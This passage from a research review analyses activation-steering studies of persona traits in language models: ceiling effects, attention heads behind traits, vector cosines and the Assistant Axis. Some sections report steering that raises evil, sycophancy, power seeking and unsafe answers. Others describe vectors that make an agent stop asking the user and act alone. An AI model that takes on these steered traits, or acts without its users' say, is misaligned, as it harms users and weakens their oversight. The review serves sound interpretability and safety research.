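The ceiling could still hide a real difference among the defaults. Perhaps sycophancy has a direction that steering could use, while patience has none. We could test this by subtracting the patience vector and seeing whether the model became impatient, but Zeng and colleagues did not try negative strengths. Other experiments suggest that steering can shift defaults. In Ogasawara and colleagues' experiment, for instance, steering against sycophancy also made the model much less warm.

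Researchers can also avoid the ceiling by measuring something that still has room to change. Wu and Henriksson steered three models in both directions along seven traits, then had them grade simulated students' answers to school exam questions. Steering gpt-oss-20b away from evil raised the average grade it gave by 0.233 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the unsteered model presumably showed so little malice that a judge scoring it for evil would have found almost nothing left to reduce. In Qwen3-32B, steering towards optimism raised grades by 0.023. Across all three models, steering towards evil or impoliteness made grading harsher, and steering towards goodness or optimism made it more lenient.

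The large shift in gpt-oss-20b may be partly a side effect of disrupting the model, which also graded 0.142 higher when steered towards hallucination. A model that makes things up may be worse at noticing mistakes. The consistent sign of the shifts across models is therefore better evidence than the size of any one shift, although the models' patterns of shifts were only moderately correlated (0.50 to 0.57).

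*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct reason to think that default behaviours have directions. Using a similar method, the researchers computed vectors for 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost, in three larger models, and found the direction along which these vectors varied most. The models' ordinary assistant behaviour lay 3% of the range from one end of that direction, compared with 27% to 50% from the nearer end of each of the next nine directions.

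Repeating the analysis with 240 traits gave a similar main direction, with "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" at one end and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" at the other. On this interpretation, calm is a direction like bitterness, and the unsteered model is already far along it. Steering toward calm could then produce only a small gain because the judge's scale ends at 100 and because the model itself may have little further to go.

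Harmless traits also appear at the far end of this range. Lu and colleagues list "goofy" and "nonchalant" among the traits least similar to the default state of Qwen 3 32B. For a Gemma model, "poetic" and "romantic" appear alongside "petty". An assistant is rarely goofy or poetic unless someone asks, so these harmless traits have low baselines too.

### Hyperbole and humour

Harmless traits with low baselines are the best test of the ceiling explanation, because they should still rise less than harmful traits if harmful traits are easier to steer for some other reason. Hyperbole, one of these harmless traits, rose more than any other trait in both models, by 42.3 points in Qwen3-8B and 45.5 in gpt-oss-20b. In Qwen3-8B, impoliteness rose by 40.8 points, rigid adherence to protocol by 39.3 and hallucination by 38.6. In gpt-oss-20b, a teacher's playfulness had the second-largest rise, at 39.8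 points, compared with 35.0 for excessive validation and 32.7 for sycophancy.

Although hyperbole can do harm by misleading people, a playful primary-school teacher clearly doesn't belong in the same category as a sycophant. Zeng and colleagues write that steering preferentially amplifies "exaggerated and undesirable styles", but their ranking supports "exaggerated" better than "undesirable".

Exaggeration is also easy for a judge model to detect. The judge was gpt-oss-20b, which scored its own answers in half of the study. Zeng and colleagues compared its scores with GPT-4.1-mini's on answers from a third model and found similar trends, but the comparison covered only evil, hallucination and sycophancy, not the harmless traits.

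Steering gpt-oss-20b towards humour lowered its humour score by 27.4 points, and Zeng and colleagues list humour among the natural traits. This result is harder to interpret because one of the sample questions was "Tell me a joke." A model that answers with a joke will score highly for humour even if it is never funny otherwise, so the baseline partly measures whether the model follows instructions. The sample question for evil, about what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet, doesn't directly request an evil answer.

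A ceiling effect can't explain why a score fell. Empathy also fell in gpt-oss-20b, by 8.4 points, and emotional containment by 15.4. The most likely explanation is that strong steering makes answers worse in general, and a score that starts near the maximum has little room to do anything but fall. Adding random vectors of the same length would have tested this, but Zeng and colleagues did not include that control.

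In other experiments, humour behaves much like the harmful traits. Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B towards evil, humour and sycophancy, and measured the average trait score they could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. Humour scored between the two harmful traits at both points where they steered the residual stream. Steering after the MLP gave 14.3 for evil, 17.8 for humour and 22.7 for sycophancy, while steering just after attention gave 22.3, 29.6 and 40.1.

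Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a larger gap between evil and humour. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at successive stages of training, before the model had learned to act as an assistant. In OLMo-3-7B, steering towards evil reached its full effect early, after about 12 billion tokens, whereas humour barely emerged by the end. They ran controls with random and shuffled vectors to check that the effects were real. The weak result for humour can't be a ceiling effect, since the model was rarely humorous even when prompted to be.

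They attribute the gap to difficulty, because simple malice is common online and takes little skill to imitate, while a joke has to be funny. Steering for humour worked better in a second model, Apertus-8B, although that model was also rarely funny when prompted to be. Lack of skill may therefore limit how far a trait can be steered, but it did not limit both models equally.

Steering towards harmful traits doesn't consistently do more damage than steering towards harmless ones, either. When Wu and Henriksson had steered models answer the exam questions themselves, humour lowered the quality of Qwen3-4B's answers most, by 0.420 on a scale from 0 to 1. In gpt-oss-20b, evil lowered quality most, by 0.443. Hallucination had the worst effect in Qwen3-32B, but no trait's effect on that model was statistically significant. Steering Qwen3-4B towards the opposite traits also lowered answer quality,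 and "serious" and "factual" were among the worst. A factual exam answer should be a good one, so the "factual" vector must have affected more than factuality.

The clearest evidence against a pure ceiling effect is the intractable traits in gpt-oss-20b. Five traits other than evil were intractable, compared with one in Qwen3-8B. These traits started low and had room to rise, but did not. Zeng and colleagues say that intractable cases are concentrated among clinicians' failings and generic traits close to harm, which fits the idea that training can make a model resist particular harmful traits. But a trait counts as intractable if the model refuses to write examples of it or if its vector has no effect, and only the second would suggest that the trait has a different form inside the model.

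### Steering two traits at once

To test how traits interact, Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of the generic traits, adding both vectors at layer 20 at the highest strength. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither fell more than 20 points below its best score when steered alone. A pair was dominant if one trait scored at least 50 while the other fell by more than 20 points, and destructive if both fell by more than 20.

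| Pair | Number | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| All pairs | 171 | 64 | 67 | 40 |

Every destructive pair combined two steerable traits, such as evil with sarcasm, anger, or sycophancy. Evil and anger hardly contradict each other, so contradictory meanings can't be the whole explanation. Two vectors at full strength also push the model further than one, perhaps too far for it to write a sensible answer. The vectors in destructive pairs were on average more alike than those in constructive pairs, which would make the combined push stronger.

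Most published examples of destructive pairs involve hostile traits, but the table doesn't separate harmless traits from harmful ones. The steerable group includes at least eight harmless traits. Zeng and colleagues chose the generic list partly to include likely clashes between harmless styles, such as sombreness and humour.

In all 22 pairs where a natural trait was combined with a steerable one and one of them dominated, the natural trait did. An unsteered model already shows the natural trait, so that trait depends less on its vector to keep a high score. The ceiling on scores explains why a natural trait can't rise, but its resistance to being displaced is a separate finding.

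These pairs also suggest that the vectors for natural traits have an effect, even though they barely change a score when used alone. When Zeng and colleagues added one to a steerable trait's vector, the steerable trait's score often fell by more than 20 points. We would expect this if natural traits had directions that work but whose effects the scale usually doesn't show. However, a random vector might have lowered the scores by a similar amount, and no such comparison exists for the pairs.

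### Dispositions, people and professions

The ceiling problem also affects comparisons between steering and prompting. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They built each vector from five prompts for the behaviour, five against it and 20 questions. They then added the vectors at layer 15 and compared the results with telling the model how to behave. The table gives average trait scores for four of their five categories.

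| Category | Steering | Prompting Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes (pirates, vegans and so on) | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for individual behaviours varied more than these averages. Steering gained most over prompting on hallucination, power seeking and sycophancy, with hallucination up by more than 60 points. It lost between 40 and 60 points on specific people, such as Marie Curie, and professions, such as doctor. Bas and Novak find the first result alarming because anyone with access to a model's activations could easily bring out these harmful behaviours.

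A large gain over prompting can mean that prompting worked badly. A model may not follow an instruction to make things up, which leaves more room for steering to raise the score. Prompting already gives a score of about 89 for public figures, so steering could add about 11 points at most. The gains for hallucination and sycophancy therefore don't show that harmful traits have stronger directions. In Llama, the average score for misalignment behaviours was only 1.9 points higher with steering than with prompting, and psychopathy scored lower with steering.

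A ceiling effect can't explain a loss of 40 to 60 points. Bas and Novak suggest that steering works well for changing how a model speaks but can't supply the knowledge it needs. A sycophantic reply needs a change of attitude, while a convincing impression of Marie Curie also needs knowledge of her work, her life and her way of speaking. Steering did make Golden Gate Claude claim to be a bridge, but it only had to keep returning to one subject, and nobody scored how well it played the part.

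The same division appears among style rules, which are neither dispositions nor especially harmful. Steering could make the model use double spacing, but it often did worse than prompting at making the model write in capital letters. Across the 50 behaviours, the separation between the two sets of examples had almost no correlation with the steered score (−0.045). Researchers therefore can't tell which traits will respond to steering just from how well their prompts worked.

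Steering also made the responses much worse. Average coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting, and relevance to the question fell to 44.0 from around 80. Raising the strength increased the trait score up to a point and then reduced it, while coherence and relevance kept falling. Bas and Novak warn that an automatic judge may score a caricature higher than a subtle, realistic performance. That would favour conspicuous traits, whether harmful or harmless, and may help explain why hyperbole did so well in the 53-trait map.

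Some traits steer better than others in these results, but harmfulness is a poor guide to which ones. The best and worst averages in the table both belong to largely harmless categories, with misalignment behaviours between them. This order also depends on steering strength. When Bas and Novak varied the strength, archetypes and style rules reached the highest peaks, at modest strengths, while personality traits and misalignment behaviours peaked lower and declined sooner. They also steered every trait at the same layer, and a layer that works well for neuroticism may not work as well for a pirate persona.

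## The attention heads where trait directions arise

Every layer adds to the residual stream, so we can't tell from a persona vector measured there which part of the network produced it. Izawa and colleagues looked for that part in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used the same kind of contrasting system prompts for three harmful traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) and three harmless ones (humour, passion and helplessness).

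### Finding the layer and the heads

They computed each trait's vector at several points in every layer, including the attention and MLP outputs before the model adds them to the residual stream. They then measured the cosine similarity between vectors from different layers. For all six traits, the direction changed gradually in the early layers, turned sharply when the model added the attention output of layer 20 in Qwen or layer 14 in Llama, and stayed nearly constant from there to the last layer.

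Such a turn could mark a depth at which the model reorganises all its activations, whatever the trait. To check, Izawa and colleagues ran the same comparison on average activations from 1,000 ordinary questions. Llama showed no sharp change at layer 14, while Qwen showed a weaker version of the pattern. They also added the trait vectors to the output of one attention layer or MLP at a time. Trait scores increased greatly only at the attention layers they had identified, except that hallucination in Qwen increased most at layer 19.

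Next they gave each head in the layer a contribution score:

s_i = u_i · v, where v = u_1 + u_2 + … + u_H

Here v is the trait vector for the layer's whole attention output, H is the number of heads, and u_i is the part of v that comes from head i. Each score measures how much of v one head accounts for, and because the parts sum to v, the scores sum to |v|². Suppose three heads contribute (5, 1), (0, 2) and (−1, −3), so v = (4, 0). Their scores are 20, 0 and −4, which sum to 16. The first head adds to the trait, the second adds something unrelated to it, and the third reduces it.

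The same heads scored highest for all six traits: heads 3, 5 and 28 in layer 20 of Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in layer 14 of Llama. The scores were dot products, which favour heads with long vectors, but the same heads scored highest when the researchers used cosines. Steering any one of the three heads in Qwen raised trait scores, although the most effective head depended on the trait. Izawa and colleagues named them Style Modulation Heads because they seemed to change a response's manner with little effect on its facts. Traits that share these heads can still have different directions.

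### Removing the heads

To test whether these heads produce the traits, Izawa and colleagues prompted Qwen to show each trait and removed high-scoring heads by setting their outputs to zero, first in layer 20, then in layers 15 and 19. Trait scores fell sharply. Removing high-scoring heads from layers 24 and 18 then made almost no difference, but this is weak evidence because the scores had already fallen. Removing randomly chosen heads instead was a better control, and it had little effect on the traits. They report this control only for Qwen.

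Removing the heads did not seem to damage the model more generally. Its coherence and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed stable. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, also stayed stable when the researchers removed the heads in layers 20 and 15, but they do not claim this for layer 19. In Llama, removing the high-scoring heads also reduced the traits, and all three measures stayed stable.

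Setting a head's output to zero can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the trait, because the head may almost never output zero normally. An earlier study of sycophancy, *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024), used mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output and is usually less disruptive. Still, disruption is an unlikely explanation for Izawa and colleagues' result, given the random-head control and the stable test scores.

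A more serious objection is that the traits in this test came from system prompts. The three heads may help the model play whatever character a prompt describes. Humour and malice would then share them because the researchers requested both in the same way. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophantic personas, describes a similar head, which pays more attention to the persona description whenever it calls for sycophancy, by almost the same amount for each of three types.

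Steering partly answers this objection. The researchers could also raise the traits by adding vectors to the heads' outputs even when the prompt asked for the opposite, such as by telling the model to avoid jokes. But these experiments don't show whether the same heads matter when a model acquires malice or playfulness through training.

### Why steering damages the text

Izawa and colleagues looked for where trait directions arise because steering the residual stream often ruins a model's writing. In one example, they asked Qwen for humorous advice on recycling and also added the humour vector. Coherence was 78.3 without steering, 45.6 at a strength of 1 and 0.3 at 2.5, when the answer was mostly the word "like". For a question about a missed deadline, coherence was 37.1 when they steered towards helplessness at 2.5. These are single examples, but they show that steering towards a harmless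 trait can severely damage a model's writing.

For all six traits in both models, coherence fell faster when Izawa and colleagues strengthened a trait than when they suppressed it. When the text collapsed, whole words in capitals and missing line breaks were common for passion, humour and sycophancy, and less common for evil, hallucination and helplessness. Each group contains both harmless and harmful traits, and the researchers suggest that emotional intensity explains the difference between the groups.

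Strong steering can make larger models incoherent too. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on 313 harmful requests, adding vectors at layers 0 to 15. At a strength of 1, every response was coherent, but only one was harmful. At a strength of 3, only 63 responses were coherent, and at 5, only four were. A low rate of harmful answers can therefore mean either that steering was too weak to change the model's behaviour or that it was so strong that the model stopped responding coherently.

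Izawa and colleagues blame the residual stream, where a vector can pick up unrelated information that steering then amplifies. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead suppose that training keeps a model's activations within a limited region and that later layers can process them reliably only there. Steering moves an activation in a straight line, so a large enough push takes it out of that region.

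To test this, they separated a model's preference for a concept from its ability to produce a coherent answer to the task. Preference rose roughly in proportion to steering strength before levelling off, while ability was highest near zero steering and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. They tested psychopathy, power seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and similar curves fitted the results well across settings. On this account, no special mechanism is needed to explain why steering toward harmful traits makes a model incoherent. The two explanations are compatible, since a vector with more unrelated content could also push activations out of their usual range sooner.

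### Where steering works best

If unrelated information causes the damage, steering the three heads directly should cause less damage. Izawa and colleagues compared this with steering the residual stream after attention or after the MLP, and with steering the whole attention output. Adding heads that work against the trait to the steered set usually made the results worse.

The table gives the highest average trait score reached with coherence at 80 or above. The prompts asked for the opposite of the trait. The columns marked "other" give the best result from the three sites that cover a whole layer.

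| Trait | Qwen, heads | Qwen, other | Llama, heads | Llama, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 18.2 | 25.8 | 29.4 | 41.4 |
| Sycophancy | 49.3 | 40.1 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
| Hallucination | 69.0 | 62.7 | 38.5 | 56.3 |
| Humour | 60.7 | 29.6 | 66.5 | 42.4 |
| Helplessness | 50.7 | 43.1 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| Passion | 94.8 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 92.4 |

The heads used for hallucination in Qwen were 8, 9 and 11 of layer 19, so even in this small model the best heads to steer were not the same for all six traits. In Llama, the same three heads were used for all six.

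Izawa and colleagues also ran the reverse comparison, prompting for each trait and subtracting its vector. Across both comparisons, head steering was best or tied for best in 11 of 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The four exceptions all involved strengthening a harmful trait (evil in both models, and sycophancy and hallucination in Llama).

These results suggest, but do not establish, a difference between harmless and harmful traits. All four exceptions among the twelve attempts to strengthen a trait involved harmful traits, which would happen only about 3% of the time if exceptions fell at random. But sycophancy in Llama counts as an exception because of a gap of 0.1 points, and most of the advantage for harmless traits comes from humour. For passion, the site made almost no difference.

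The pattern also depends on how the researchers scored the results. For each site, they drew a curve of trait score against coherence, and the scores above come from its upper edge. When they used the lower edge instead, heads became the best site for evil and sycophancy in Llama. The exceptions were then evil in Qwen, and hallucination and helplessness in Llama, one of which is a harmless trait.

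### Do harmful traits need more than style?

Izawa and colleagues also tested the steered models' general abilities. Steering the heads did the least damage for harmless traits, but for harmful ones, steering the residual stream sometimes preserved more of the model's knowledge and ability to follow instructions. They conclude that harmful responses involve more than style and arise from circuits that partly overlap with those for factual reasoning and instruction following.

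The comparison is between places to steer, so it doesn't directly show that harmful traits reduce a model's abilities more than harmless ones do. In their appendix, Izawa and colleagues also say that steering the heads does worse on MMLU and IFEval when strengthening traits in general. When they steered the residual stream, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination. A model pushed to invent facts could easily do worse on a test of facts, so hallucination is probably an exception more for that reason than because it is harmful.

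The suppression results are also hard to reconcile with a simple version of their interpretation. If much of a harmful response came from elsewhere in the network, subtracting the trait vector at three heads should leave some of the response intact. On a scale where higher scores mean better suppression, evil scored 100.0 in Qwen and 99.9 in Llama, about the same as humour at 100.0 in both. Sycophancy scored about 91 in both, higher than passion at 85.5 and 81.8.

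The heads could still be necessary for malice without being sufficient. To strengthen malice, steering has to overcome a prompt that asks for ethical answers and, presumably, safety training that favours them too, whereas to strengthen humour it mainly has to overcome a prompt. Suppressing malice moves the model back towards behaviour its training already encourages. This would explain why steering the heads removes malice well but adds it less well, even if malice takes the same form as other traits.

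Harmful personas may also be further from the model's usual outputs. Izawa and colleagues report that coherence collapses faster when steering takes a model towards unusual behaviour. But harmless traits can also be far from usual behaviour, since Lu and colleagues found that "goofy" and "poetic" were among the traits least like the default assistant. The results for humour also count against distance as a full explanation. Steering the residual stream towards humour badly damaged Qwen's text, which suggests that humour is also far from the model's usual behaviour, yet humour benefited most from moving the intervention to the attention heads.

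A direct test would measure each trait's distance from the default in the same model, then compare harmless and harmful traits at similar distances. Izawa and colleagues did not do this, and with only three traits in each group, they could not have separated the effects of distance, safety training and harmfulness.

### Other studies of sycophancy heads

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) also traces a trait to a small set of heads, but by a different method. The researchers studied cases where a model gives a correct answer and abandons it when the user objects. They trained simple classifiers to detect these reversals from the activations of Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, then steered the models along the directions the classifiers had learned.

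Steering attention heads in the middle layers reduced the share of correct answers that Llama abandoned from 51.7% to 25.0%. Steering the MLP or the residual stream lowered it only to about 44%, and adding a random direction at the heads had about the same effect. In Gemma, steering the heads reduced the share from 40.7% to 34.4%. Steering the MLP or the residual stream slightly increased it, even though a classifier detected sycophancy in the residual stream at layer 15 with 99.6% accuracy.

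These results agree with Izawa and colleagues' finding that heads can be a better place to steer than the residual stream. It's less clear that the two teams found the same kind of head. Genadi and colleagues' heads attend particularly to the user's objection and the model's apology, whereas Izawa and colleagues' method doesn't need an objection. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* had already identified 64 influential heads in the same sort of challenge, many more than three. Attention patterns alone can also mislead. In *Gotta Catch them all*, removing the head whose attention shifted most under sycophantic personas barely affected the output.

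Genadi and colleagues compared sycophancy with truthfulness, a desirable trait, but did not test humour or passion. About a third of the 32 most informative heads for sycophancy were also among the 32 most informative for truthfulness. Steering towards truthfulness made answers more accurate but did not reduce the reversals much. Two traits can therefore share only some of their heads, even when both concern whether an answer is true.

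### Larger models

Izawa and colleagues extended their analysis to two larger models with different designs. In Gemma-3-12B, steering the attention output worked in many of the middle layers, from 18 to 28, and the layers where the trait direction turned depended on the trait. Coherence did not fall even at the highest trait scores, so steering does not always cause the loss of coherence seen in Qwen2.5-7B.

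In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates only part of its network for each token, layers 27, 32 and 39 were effective. Some heads again scored highly for every trait, but the scores predicted less reliably which heads would steer well. The best layer also differed from trait to trait. Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger models have room to spread a function over more layers, though the differences in design could also be responsible. They do not report whether the best layers differed between harmful and harmless traits.

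## How far trait directions point the same way

Malice, sycophancy and humour share attention heads in Izawa and colleagues' two main models, but their trait vectors may still point in different directions. The cosine between two vectors measures how closely their directions match. Its value depends on how researchers built the vectors, and two vectors can affect behaviour in similar ways even if they point in different directions.

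### What chance produces

Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√d, positive or negative. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so its chance level is about 0.016. We can derive this rule by rotating the space so that the first direction lies along the first coordinate axis. If the second direction has length 1, the cosine is its first coordinate. Its squared coordinates add up to 1 and are equal on average, so each averages 1/d, and the typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√d.

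This baseline assumes that trait vectors could point anywhere, which may not be true. For each model, Lu and colleagues computed 377 to 463 vectors for characters the model can play, and found that 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among them. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.23 in a 19-dimensional space and about 0.5 in a 4-dimensional space. These figures are rough, because the other 30% of the variation lies outside those directions. Still, a cosine of 0.3 could be quite ordinary for two character vectors, even if it would be very surprising for two arbitrary directions in the model's full space.

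### Vectors for the Big Five

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the cosines between vectors for the Big Five personality traits in four models in *Persona Non Grata*. For each trait, they used 200 pairs of sentences matched for length, topic and structure, with one sentence in each pair from the high end of the trait and one from the low end. Each vector is the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token, scaled to length 1.

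The average cosine was about 0.09 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.08 in Gemma-3-27B, which Li and colleagues call a weak correlation. For Llama, that is nearly six times the 0.016 expected for a random pair. But most of the overlap doesn't show in the average, because positive and negative cosines cancel out.

| Model | Average cosine | Lowest pair | Highest pair | Average with neuroticism reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
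| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.09 | −0.39 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.08 | −0.47 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.22 | −0.31 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.15 | −0.51 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The last column is calculated from the published cosines by reversing the neuroticism vector, which changes the sign of every cosine that involves it. Psychologists could equally call the trait "emotional stability" and score it in the opposite direction. Doing so raises Llama's average from 0.09 to 0.30, so the average is a poor measure of how much the traits overlap. The individual pairs are more informative, and many are far above the chance level for arbitrary directions.

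Some of this overlap could come from the extraction method. If the high sentences for all five traits differ from the low ones in the same way besides the trait itself, that difference enters all five vectors. If a shared component makes up a fraction s of each vector's length and the vectors are otherwise perpendicular, the cosine between any two of them is s², so a component with only 30% of the length gives a cosine of 0.09. Matching the sentences for length and topic removes some shared differences, but the high sentences might still be more emphatic or more approving.

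In all four models, the vectors for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness have positive cosines with one another. The neuroticism vector has negative cosines with them, except for a value of 0.007 with agreeableness in Gemma. This pattern matches people's preferences, since most would like to have the first four traits but few would choose to be neurotic. The vectors may therefore share a component for how favourably people regard the trait, in addition to whatever distinguishes each one. This would matter for comparing harmless with harmful traits, because two harmful traits could have similar vectors simply because people disapprove of both.

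The overlap could also be genuine. Big Five scores are correlated in people, and a model trained on descriptions of people may have learned those correlations. Li and colleagues found that the pattern of cosines correlated at 0.90 to 0.99 between models, so it isn't an accident of one model's training. It could still be an effect of the sentences, which presumably were the same for every model.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by using the same method to build a vector from sentences that differ only in how approving they are, removing that direction from the trait vectors, and measuring the cosines again. They could also compare vectors built by different methods, where existing results already conflict. *PERSONA* built its vectors from a model's answers under contrasting system prompts and found a cosine of 0.635 between "outgoing" and "careless" in Qwen2.5-7B. In Li and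 colleagues' data, extraversion has a positive cosine with conscientiousness in all four models, from 0.16 to 0.50, so it points away from carelessness. The studies differ in their models as well as their methods, but the opposite signs suggest that neither result simply reflects how language models represent the two traits.

The average cosine similarity between the Big Five vectors also varies with layer depth. Between the earliest and latest layers measured, it fell by 0.108 in Llama but by only 0.018 in Gemma. The figures in the table are averages over many layers.

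### Harmless traits and refusal

The cosines between the Big Five traits don't compare harmless with harmful traits, because none of the five is harmful in the way that malice is. Li and colleagues also compared the Big Five directions with the direction for refusal in Llama. Conscientiousness, the most responsible-sounding trait, pointed furthest away from refusal, with a cosine of −0.16 averaged over layers. The average was about −0.1 for agreeableness and openness, −0.03 for extraversion and +0.08 for neuroticism.

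One possible reason is that refusing leaves a task unfinished, which a conscientious worker would avoid. The signs also match the approval pattern, since the four favourable traits share one sign and neuroticism has the opposite one. If refusals resemble disapproving text, a single shared component could produce all five signs. Either way, a vector for a desirable trait can have a component that works against a safety behaviour.

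Two studies make more direct comparisons. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared sycophancy with genuine agreement, and Ogasawara and colleagues compared it with warmth. Because each study paired a harmful trait with a harmless one that closely resembles it, they show how well a model separates similar traits, but not whether the directions for harmful traits generally point away from those for harmless ones. To test that, researchers would need to measure cosines between less closely related traits, such as malice and humour, at the same layer of the same model. They would also need to compare these with the cosines between two harmful traits and between two harmless ones.

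### Large overlap with a modest side effect

Even a reliable cosine may not predict how steering towards one trait affects another. *PERSONA* describes its vectors as approximately perpendicular, but some pairs are far from perpendicular. "Calm" and "dependable" have a cosine of 0.751, and "nervous" and "careless" have a cosine of 0.601. When the researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B towards "nervous" at a strength of 2, the score for nervousness rose from 13.0 to 96.8. The score for carelessness rose from 2.8 to 18.2, an increase 18% as large.

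Steering with the nervous vector at a strength of 2 raised the carelessness score to only 18.2, which is surprisingly low given how much the nervous and careless vectors overlap. This steering moves the activation along the careless direction by 2 × 0.601, or 1.2 times the length of the nervous vector. If the two vectors have similar lengths, it should make the model about as careless as adding the careless vector at a strength of 1, which raised the score to 83.8. The careless vector may be much longer. If it isn't, the part the two vectors share is not what makes the model careless.

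The side effects were additive. At a strength of 1, the "inventive" vector raised carelessness by 0.7 points and the "nervous" vector raised it by 7.7. Adding both vectors raised it by 8.4, exactly the sum. Researchers can therefore sometimes predict the side effects of a combination by measuring each vector separately, even when the cosines alone would mislead them.

In another experiment, the researchers held "outgoing" at a strength of 1 and varied "compassionate" from −1 to 2. At layer 20, agreeableness ranged from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion stayed between 84.2 and 86.1. Two trait vectors can therefore have nearly independent effects or overlapping ones, and a researcher couldn't predict which from the traits' names.

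Harmless traits also affected the model's safety. The unsteered model gave unsafe answers to 25.3% of a standard set of harmful requests. Steering towards "inventive" raised the rate to 29.8%, slightly above the 29.1% for "careless". Steering towards "nervous" lowered it to 21.1%, and "consistent", which here means preferring established methods, lowered it to 20.5%. "Self-interested", the least attractive trait of the ten, barely changed the rate, but the steering also barely produced the trait, which scored only 12.6 out of 100. The changes are small and come without margins of error, so the exact order means little. Still, there is no sign here that a vector's effect on safety depends on whether its label sounds harmful.

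### Similar behaviour with little overlap

Perpendicular vectors can also have the same effect on a trait, at least in principle. Suppose a model's tendency to act without permission depends only on the first number in its activation. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0, but adding either one raises the first number by 1, so both would increase that tendency equally. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many mutually perpendicular vectors could share a small component like this.

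Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, reports what looks like a real case. The study concerns five traits of AI agents in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks (which the paper calls risk calibration) and deference. For each trait, Yap trained a linear classifier to tell from the features of a sparse autoencoder whether a prompt called for a high or a low level of the trait. The classifier gives each feature i a weight w_i, and adding up the features' directions with these weights gives a steering vector:

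v = w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + … + w_F d_F

Yap then gave the model 50 tasks and tools to run code, search the web, read and write files, and ask the user questions. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user. Steering towards autonomy at a strength of 2 reduced the average number of questions per task from 1.04 to 0.12 and raised the average number of other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10.

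The other vectors also made the model ask less. The table shows each effect at a strength of 2, measured as the change in the average divided by the typical spread between tasks. A value of 0.8 or more usually counts as large.

| Steered towards | Tasks without a question to the user | Other tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 |
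| Risk-taking | 1.29 | 0.26 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The cosine similarity between any two of the five vectors was at most 0.086. Yap concludes that the traits share a single "agency axis" in behaviour, running from deferring to the user to acting alone, but that this axis is not a single direction in the activations.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. A task counts as autonomous if the model never asks the user anything, so a task where the model does nothing also counts. The persistence and risk-taking vectors have the largest effects in the first column, but they hardly increased other tool calls. Yap describes both as producing suppression, meaning that the model stopped asking questions but did nothing else instead. Steering may have damaged the model rather than shifted it towards acting alone. Only the autonomy, tool use and deference vectors clearly replaced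 questions with action.

The deference vector may have worked as intended, even though the result seems to contradict the expectation that a deferential model would ask more questions. The prompts for this trait called for behavior such as following instructions literally and not challenging the user, and a model that behaves this way may well carry out the task without asking. In that case, counting questions was a poor way to measure deference.

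The cosines are also hard to interpret because the five vectors come from four different layers, and a direction may not mean the same thing at layer 15 as at layer 23. Yap acknowledges this and considers the comparison of tool use with risk-taking the most meaningful, since both vectors come from layer 21. Their cosine in the residual stream was −0.065, compared with a magnitude of about 0.022 expected by chance. The two vectors are nearly perpendicular, and both reduced questions, but only the tool-use vector led to much more action.

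Even the three vectors that worked had different effects on which tools the model used. Under the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code, which the unsteered model never did. Under the tool-use vector at a strength of 3, 88% of calls were web searches. The deference vector produced a more even mix of calls. A broad measure such as "acts without asking" can hide these differences.

Steering for autonomy only while the model was writing, not while it was reading the prompt, had no detectable effect. Yap infers that the model decides whether to ask or act before it starts to write. If so, several unrelated vectors could disturb that same early decision, which would explain why they had similar effects. Whether the traits are harmful depends on the task, since acting without permission saves time when the model is looking something up but can be disastrous when it is clearing out a folder.

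### The Assistant Axis

Comparing traits in pairs shows only part of how they are arranged. Lu and colleagues surveyed 275 roles in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, the models answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, for a total of 1,200 answers. One question asked how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work. A judge model sorted the answers by whether the answering model had fully played the role, partly played it while still identifying as an AI, or not played it. The researchers averaged the activations within each of the first two groups to get the role's vectors.

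They also recorded the model answering the same questions as itself, under neutral instructions or none. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two kinds of average:

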